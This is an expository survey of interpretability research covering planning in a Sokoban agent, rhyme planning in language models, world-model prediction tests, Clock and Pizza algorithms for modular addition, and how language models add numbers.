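Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute. Training rewarded this habit, though it looks like dithering. The plan in the network's activations predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

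Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans came mostly from watching the decoded paths change. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores its plan in what they call path channels. Each channel has one activation per square, and a high value means, for example, that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

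The network builds its paths with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies at every square to combine values from neighboring squares. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing routes that lead to dead ends. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. To test this, the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions in a puzzle with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

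This is better evidence of search than the chess results provide, because the network develops alternative routes and selects one. The kernels also encode part of a transition model, since they put activation on the square that a move would reach. Each kernel may be just a local reflex, like the heuristics in Othello-GPT, but together they form a procedure that can handle routes the network never saw in training. When the researchers strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. The procedure is still specific to a grid. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

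### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line, although it writes one token at a time and could wait until the end of the line to look for one. In their main example, the model continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit".

To look for a plan, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to re-express the model's MLP computations as 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" from another poem changed the prediction for the last word only when the researchers did it at the newline, several words before the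 rhyme. They also injected planned words into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

The injections show that the model can write a line toward a word that its activations already represent at the newline. It is less clear how often the model chooses such a word by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. They compared positions in a single poem.

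Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to extend the result to four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no sign of a plan at the newline. Steering had an effect at one position, the last token before the rhyme or, in one case, the token before that, which is compatible with improvisation. When he injected a word at the newline and let a model write the whole line, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples and the rhyme stayed the same. He also replaced all of the model's activations at the newline with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

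Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation. Lindsey's team had traced features back from the model's answer. Jacopin lacked the tools to do that, so he searched instead for features that directly promote rhyming words. His search could miss a plan in another form, though replacing all the activations should have moved it.

Looking ahead may depend on a model's size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in larger models only, probes at the newline predict the rhyme better than probes at the words after it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But when the researchers kept the words leading up to the new rhyme and stopped steering, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. So a model may settle on a rhyme early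 without choosing the words before it to fit.

Size can't be the whole explanation either. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "light" is active on the newline after a couplet's first line, where the model still needs a rhyme, but not on the one after the second. The corresponding feature in Llama isn't active on newlines. Both models can write couplets, so a correct rhyme is weak evidence of planning in either.

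### High scores with poor predictions

The Sokoban agent learned to plan without a built-in model of the puzzle. Some other agents have a latent world model, a component that engineers designed to predict the future. An encoder compresses what the agent observes into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Good performance by such an agent does not by itself show that its world model predicts well.

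*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested this with three systems. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each learn a world model together with a controller trained to earn reward on a particular task. LeWM learns only to predict, and a separate planner later uses its predictions to choose actions. The tasks were simple simulations such as CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced.

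Their main measure is latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model starts from the beginning of an episode and receives the actions that were actually taken, but no further observations. It predicts one latent state after another, each from its own previous prediction. After H steps, the researchers compare the predicted state ẑ with the state z that the encoder computes from the real observations:

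LRC(H) = 1 − Σ |z − ẑ|² / Σ |z − z̄|²

The sums run over episodes, and z̄ is the average of z across them. Perfect predictions score 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%. The score can also be negative.

When the systems received the true positions and velocities, their predictions were good. With camera images the picture was different. TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6% after 10 steps when it saw the last three images. A single image contains no information about speed, so the researchers also trained versions that received the true velocities along with the image, though not during the prediction test itself. These are some of the results for CartPole:

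| System | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its predictions after 30 steps were good or nearly worthless. LeWM, whose planner relies only on its predictions, earned little reward when it learned from images, even with an LRC of 94.4%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that 30 steps is much shorter than the time it takes to swing the pole up. They claim in their abstract that none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modeling the environment. This fits the agents that learned from images, but it is too strong for LeWM with the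 true state, which predicted almost perfectly and did well.

Encoding the present accurately doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) could read the positions of the ball and paddle from two learned simulators of Atari games, but these positions describe the current state of the game, as does the board read from Othello-GPT. Probes in the control tasks also usually recovered positions well, but velocities less well.

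A low LRC doesn't prove that the dynamics model is wrong. In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact dynamics of CartPole but added noise to the encoder, and the LRC collapsed, although the reward could stay high. The choice of test episodes may also have lowered the scores of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. The episodes came from random actions, while the two models learned mostly from their own attempts at the task. Like the taxi network trained on shortest routes, they may predict poorly away from their usual paths. This can't be the only reason for the low scores, because the versions that received the true state did well on the same kind of episodes.

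Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two explanations for how an agent can succeed with such a poor model. It may rely on shortcuts that suit its particular task. Or the policy network, which proposes actions, and the value network, which estimates future reward, may contain the missing information and compensate for errors in the dynamics model. The results suggest that high rewards are not good evidence of an accurate world model. But the researchers did not look inside the policy and value networks, so we still don't know whether the agent as a whole looks ahead. Finding out would take the kind of probing and editing that revealed plans in the Sokoban agent, which had no separate world model to test.

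## Different algorithms behind the same modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 8 + 7 = 15 and the hour hand starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. To add modulo another whole number n, one adds two numbers below n and subtracts n if the total reaches it. Nobody can test a chess network on every position, but modular addition has only n² possible sums, so researchers can check them all and leave no doubt about what a network can do. Small networks learn to get every sum right, but they don't all seem to do it in the same way.

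### Adding angles: the Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and computes a logit for each possible answer c. The researchers worked out its procedure, later known as the Clock algorithm, from its parameters and activations.

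The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. Number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 360°/n, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). On a clock face, w is 30°, the first coordinate measures how far a point lies toward 12, and the second measures how far it lies toward 3. So 8 is at 240°, or (−0.50, −0.87), and 7 is at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.50).

Next, the network adds the two angles. It has only coordinates to work with, so it needs the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

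cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

For 8 + 7, the first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the result is the point (0, 1), which is 3 o'clock.

Finally, the network scores each answer c by how close it lies to this point:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

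The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are much closer together, and the runner-up scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. On a circle with frequency k, number a sits at the angle kwa. On a clock face with k = 5, the neighbors of 3 are 8 and 10 instead of 2 and 4. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives the answer 3 a total of 2, while the next best answers, 1 and 5, get only 1. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

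Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the MLP's activations and measuring the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answers little probability. If the account is right, the logits depend on only ten directions in those activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Removing the rest of the activations instead halved the original loss.

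### Memorizing first, then adding

The network did not start out with this algorithm. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported such late jumps, called grokking, in 2022.

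A network that can do only the sums it trained on has memorized them, much like a lookup table. The network later switched to the Clock algorithm because of weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters during training. Parameters stay large only if they keep reducing the loss. The Clock algorithm needs smaller parameters than memorizing thousands of sums does, so weight decay favors it once both methods work.

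Nanda and colleagues tracked the Clock's development with two progress measures. The restricted loss is calculated using only the parts of the logits that belong to the five frequencies, so it measures how well the Clock does by itself. The excluded loss is calculated on the training sums after removing those parts, so it measures how well the network does without the Clock.

| Epochs | Loss on training and test sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What happens inside |
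|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls | The network memorizes |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises | The Clock forms and takes over the training sums |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Keeps falling | Levels off | Weight decay removes the memorized sums |

For 8,000 epochs, the network's performance hardly changed while its mechanism did. A test at epoch 9,000 would have shown the network failing to add numbers it hadn't trained on, even though it already contained much of a general method for adding. The leftovers of memorization were hiding that method. Nanda and colleagues say that the circuit was complete well before the jump, which is a little too strong, because the restricted loss was still falling during the last phase.

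The researchers computed the progress measures with the frequencies of the finished network, so they could not have used them to predict the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically apply such measures in retrospect. The review also describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explain grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. They used this explanation to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing after further training on too few examples.

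Grokking also depends on the training setup. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

### Averaging and doubling: the Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. An attention block can do this because it multiplies the information it carries by weights computed from the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed those weights at a constant value, so the attention block could only add. They trained this network to add modulo 59, and it still got every sum right.

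The MLP does the rest of the computation. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues found that the network adds using averages and absolute values, and called this the Pizza algorithm.

It starts with the same two points on the circle and takes their midpoint. For 8 + 7, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), which points to half past seven, or 225°. Doubling the angle gives 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

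The angle must be doubled because the midpoint can also point the opposite way. For example, 11 + 4 is 3 too, but the midpoint of 11 and 4 points to half past one, or 45°, which again doubles to 90°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the center, and each of the other answers has its own line.

To double the angle, the network relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. In a simplified version, the new coordinates are

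x = |cos(wa) + cos(wb)| / 2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)| / 2

y = the same expression, with both points first turned back by 45°

For 8 + 7, x is 0.68 − 0.68 = 0 and y is 0.97 − 0 = 0.97. The point (0, 0.97) lies in the direction of 3 o'clock, just inside the circle.

The method fails for 9 + 3. The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other, at (0, −1) and (0, 1), so their midpoint is the center, which has no angle to double. The sums 8 + 2 and 10 + 4 have the same midpoint, although the three answers are 12, 10 and 2. The Clock's formulas work for all three sums. For 9 + 3 they give (1, 0), which is 12 o'clock.

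The same weakness shows in the scores:

Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It is the same for every c, so it can't change which answer comes first unless it is zero. But it shrinks the lead of the right answer, and a smaller lead means a lower probability. On a clock face with one frequency, these are the scores of the right answer:

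| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 = 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 = 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 | 0 |

Two networks can be equally accurate and still differ in how confident they are about particular sums. The real networks avoid failures in part because the modulus, 59, is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, and because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention still got every sum right.

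Zhong and colleagues also used two measures to sort networks automatically. The first is how much the logit of the right answer varies among sums with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies overall. A network using Pizza should score low, and the network with constant attention scored 0.17, compared with 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. The second measure compares how the output changes with small changes in a and in b. In Pizza only the midpoint matters, so the two effects should match. Their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other.

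The researchers then varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs. Networks with strong attention used the Clock, those with weak attention used Pizza, and the change was fairly sharp. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many others fit neither. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated curves that the researchers did not explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which seems too strong given the 34% figure.

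### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong's team had checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does this. Let s be half the sum of the two angles, which is the direction of the midpoint. Each neuron has its own phase φ, a fixed angle that determines which directions it responds to. It computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, and adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). Because the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, the sum over all neurons approximates an integral:

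∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2s − wc)

Since 2s = w(a + b), the right side is the Clock's score for c, times a constant. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and no neuron doubles an angle by itself. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over the neurons was within 3% to 5% of the true integral. They also proved from the parameters alone that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bound is much looser than the measured error, but it shows that their account captures something about the network that holds for all inputs.

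They also trained 150 other networks with constant attention. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the account requires. In those 100 networks, the measured error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

Yip and colleagues then found something that complicates the use of scores to identify the algorithm. Their main network had constant attention, yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The reason is that its neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one. This adds a term proportional to

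−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

The new term is positive when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza score is close to zero. If, for illustration, the new term has half the weight of the Pizza score, the factor multiplying cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of ranging from 0 to 1, and even 9 + 3 gets the right answer. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such additional circles but thought they mattered little for the final answers. A network can therefore average and double and still produce scores that look like the Clock's, so the scores alone are a poor guide to the algorithm.

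### The case for a single algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary attention use the Pizza method too. Their argument starts with the signal that a neuron receives before it applies ReLU. They model this signal as one wave in a plus one wave in b. If both waves have the same phase φ, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ · [cos(wa) + cos(wb)] − sin φ · [sin(wa) + sin(wb)]

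The brackets contain twice the midpoint's coordinates. Such a neuron depends on a and b only through their midpoint, whichever kind of attention the network has. In the Clock, by contrast, the angles are added before the signal reaches the neurons.

To test this, the researchers downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong's team. In both, the signals to neurons of the same frequency formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the circle expected from the Clock algorithm. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. The two designs gave almost the same pattern, with most neurons responding most strongly when a and b were nearly equal.

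This also weakens the original evidence for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues had shown that numbers enter their network as points on circles and that the MLP's activations contain the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Both are also true of Pizza, whose MLP computes the same quantities up to the factor that depends on a − b. Like correct answers, these measurements don't establish how the network gets from the circles to the summed angle.

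Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", but results in their appendix make this look too strong. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a signal that depends on a + b, as the Clock requires. Zhong's second measure doesn't always separate the two designs, but its distribution still differed strongly between them. Networks with ordinary attention probably use mostly the Pizza method with some of the Clock mixed in.

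In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the more general claim that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The two teams overlap, so their results are not independent support for each other. The theorem says that if n is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the remainders after dividing by those numbers determine a number modulo n. For example, 12 = 3 × 4, so we can find 8 + 7 modulo 12 from its remainders after dividing by 3 and 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 0, which allows the answers 3, 6, 9 and 12. Dividing by 4 leaves 3, which allows 3, 7 and 11. Only 3 is on both lists.

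This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks replace the lists with groups of numbers that are close together on one circle. On a clock face, the numbers around the answer 3 are 2, 3 and 4 with frequency 1, and 10, 3 and 8 with frequency 5. Again, only 3 belongs to both groups. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the network adds up the evidence from all of them.

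The account predicts that a few frequencies are enough even for a large n. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random and adds up the Clock scores. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Four frequencies are enough for n = 113, and twelve for n = 1,000,000, to give an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1). In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. In networks with one to four layers, the researchers could also replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. When n was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that fit its factors.

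More recent papers have not settled the matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, reports both the discovery of two algorithms and the claim to have unified them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) sets a stricter test for an algorithm than periodic activations, requiring terms that multiply a factor from a by a factor from b. In the image generator it studied, the attention block supplied the separate factors and the products appeared in the MLP. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) returns to the network that adds modulo 113 and measures how far its computation departs from exact rotation. It uses inputs between the whole numbers, which never occur in the task, so any departures need not affect the answers.

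### At which level are two adders the same?

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and which steps lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers how the physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may do so with decimal or binary digits, and it may be built from gears or transistors.

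All the networks that get every sum right are the same at the computational level. They all differ at the implementational level, if that means individual neurons and weights, because even networks of the same design end up with different parameters when they start from different random values. The disagreement is about the algorithmic level, and much of it comes from how finely that level is described. "Use several circles and combine the evidence each gives about the answer" fits both the Clock and Pizza, while the finer description "multiply the coordinates" fits only the Clock. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out their algorithm, and they compare their account to a standard method for searching a set of connected points, which programmers can implement in different ways.

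This description is general, but it doesn't fit a network that has memorized its training sums, and its prediction about the number of frequencies could have turned out false. To explain why a network is more confident about 8 + 7 than about 10 + 5, we also need to know whether it uses the midpoint.

How much detail we need in describing the algorithm therefore depends on what we want to explain. We can verify that a network adds modulo 59 by checking all 3,481 sums. The discovery of the Pizza algorithm doesn't change that result, but it does refute the claim that every such network learns the clock-face method. Knowing that a network combines several circles is enough to explain why it gets new sums right. To predict which sums it will get wrong after losing some of its circles, we also need to know which algorithm it uses. With only one circle left, the network with constant attention failed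 at particular differences between a and b, while the accuracy of the one with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference.

An interpretationist can say that both networks add and that one is less sure of some sums. An internal realist may also require the right kind of process, and could deny that a network adds if it only repeats memorized sums. But it would be odd to require the Clock specifically. We say that a child who counts on her fingers and an adult who carries digits can both add, though they use different procedures. Language models also seem to represent numbers partly as points on circles, but they can be given far more sums than anyone can check, so the procedure they use bears on whether they can add at all.

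## How language models add numbers

A language model learns from general text that includes some sums, but people can also give it sums that nobody has written down before. If it continues "226 − 68 =" with 158, it may have stored that subtraction during training, or it may have learned a method like the one taught in school, working through the columns from the right and borrowing or carrying where necessary. Researchers who looked inside several language models instead found many neurons that each respond to some rough property of the sum, and they disagree about whether this amounts to a procedure for adding.

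### Where the answer comes from

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. Llama3-8B receives any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive separate digits and has to produce the whole answer in one step. With numbers up to 300, it got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, but only 84% of multiplications.

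To find the components that matter, the researchers ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and patched in the output of one MLP or attention head from a random other sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If that component helps to produce the answer, 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. They measured the effect as

E = ½ · [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

where P is a probability before patching and P* the same probability afterwards. For example, if patching raised 38 from 1% to 2% and lowered 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect would be ½ · (1 + 0.5), or 0.75.

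Only a few attention heads had a large effect. Three of them are used for all four operations in Llama3-8B, and each copies information to the equals sign from either the first number, the operator or the second number. The MLPs in the second half of the network then do most of the computation at the equals sign. Linear probes could read the answer from the activations only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. A circuit of these heads and all the MLPs had an average faithfulness of 0.96, calculated as for the verb circuits except that the logit of the right answer was divided by the highest logit of any token.

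Most neurons in those MLPs contribute little. When the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average values, the circuit still produced the right answers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are important only for that operation, so the researchers treated the four operations as separate circuits.

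### Adding up the votes for 158

When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, and that pattern raises the logits of some numbers and lowers those of others. Ignoring the processing in later layers, the score of a possible answer c is therefore a sum over neurons n:

score(c) = Σₙ (activation of n) · (how much n promotes c)

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each important neuron for every pair of numbers and found that many of the plots showed simple patterns. They sorted these into five types:

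| Type of rule | The neuron fires when… | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the answer lies in an interval | the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | the answer is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | a number or the answer has certain digits | the answer has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same | in subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
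| Several results | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Here is how such rules can pick out 158. The first rule below comes from a neuron the researchers found in layer 24, and the other three are of types they describe. In this simplified version, each rule gives one vote to every answer that fits it.

| Rule that fires for 226 − 68 | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
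|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| The answer is between 100 and 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| The answer ends in 8 | 1 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer has a 5 in the tens place | | 1 | 1 | | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A neuron can follow most of these rules without working out the answer. Since 226 is about 230 and 68 is about 70, the difference must be near 160, which is enough for both range rules. The last digit depends only on the 6 and the 8. The tens digit is harder because it depends on whether the units column borrows. Some neurons in the earlier of these layers respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is below 100, and seem to prepare information for later neurons instead of promoting particular answers.

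The researchers assigned the types automatically, matching a neuron to a rule that applies to k sums if at least 60% of those sums were among the k that activated the neuron most. For rules about the answer, they also considered which answers the neuron promotes. This matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The labels are approximate, since a neuron can match a rule even if 40% of the rule's sums are not among those that activate it most. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types by looking for patterns that people recognize.

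### Removing the rules

The plots show when a neuron fires, but not whether the model depends on it. The researchers therefore ablated all the neurons that follow a given rule and tested the model on sums it had previously solved, 100 that fit the rule and 100 that don't. Accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, and for most rules it fell less on the sums that didn't.

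The model can still add correctly after losing a rule because the rules overlap. In the vote table, 158 still wins without the rule that the answer lies between 100 and 200, though it ties with 168 without the rule about the tens digit. The researchers also found that many neurons don't fire for some of the sums that fit their rule, so other neurons must already be compensating.

In a second test, the researchers chose a sum, worked out which rules should apply to it, and removed neurons that follow those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons that follow other rules. This is stronger evidence than the plots alone, because they predicted which neurons a particular sum depends on.

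Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the wrong ones, though the researchers had suspected that fewer might. Those rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer, which the researchers consider the main reason for the errors.

Copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training showed no switch from memorizing to a general method like the one in modular addition. The model's rules accumulated gradually and were the main source of its correct answers at every stage. However, the earliest copy studied was the first one that was good at arithmetic, so an earlier method could have disappeared before then.

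The researchers conclude that these models use a bag of heuristics, as another team had suggested for Othello-GPT, rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The experiments support the claim that the answer comes from many overlapping rules. Those rules might still follow a common plan, which the researchers didn't look for when they classified and removed rules.

### Numbers on a helix

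In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for such a plan in how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

Their analysis of GPT-J's activations showed that some components repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, while another grows roughly in proportion to the number. They combined these into a shape they call a generalized helix. An ordinary helix is a coil, like a spiral staircase, on which a point is determined by how far around and how high up it is. With a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another. The generalized helix has four such circles and a single direction for height. In symbols, the activation for a number a is approximately

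h(a) = C · [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The circle of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, that of period 10 gives the last digit, and that of period 100 gives a rough position between 0 and 99.

To test whether the model uses this shape, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum, such as 20 + 31, and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's version of another number, such as 45. If the helix contains the information the model uses to add, the logit of 76 should rise. At the best layer, the logit of the new answer rose by 7.21 on average. Using the model's real activation for the new number raised it by 8.34, and using a version that kept only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to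 the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations themselves.

The helix explains less about other tasks. It did worse than the nine-direction comparison for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J also seems to represent numbers from 100 up differently, so the result covers only part of the range that Nikankin's team tested.

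GPT-J then adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method of adding angles in modular addition, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Circles and a summed angle are also compatible with the Pizza algorithm, so they don't establish that GPT-J uses the Clock. The evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix and uses it to answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

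The circles make the model less sensitive to noise. The researchers fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers, and the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers using only positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. A small error on a line with a hundred positions can give the wrong number, whereas a circle of period 10 has only ten positions, which are easier to tell apart.

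GPT-J's addition score varied widely between tests. It got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's additions right but only 23% of those in Nikankin's study, which included larger numbers and used a different prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with bare sums and got significantly better results after adding an instruction to output only a number. Someone who saw only the 23% score might have doubted that GPT-J could add, although it has a mechanism for adding numbers below 100.

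### One mechanism described twice?

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how GPT-J represents numbers, and Nikankin's team describes what single neurons respond to, so the two accounts may fit together. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the signal that each important neuron receives as a sum of waves. For a neuron that mainly follows the last digit of the sum, the largest wave might be

cos( 2π(a + b − 8) / 10 )

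Suppose the signal to a neuron is a wave with a period of 10 that is highest when a + b ends in 8 and lowest when it ends in 3. If the neuron fires only near the peak, it follows the rule "the answer ends in 8", or something close to it. A wave with a period of 100 peaks once in every hundred numbers, which gives a rule about the range the answer falls in. When researchers replaced the signals to the top neurons with these fitted waves and ablated all the other neurons, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the actual signals. Many of the heuristics in GPT-J may therefore be what a neuron computes when it reads a helix.

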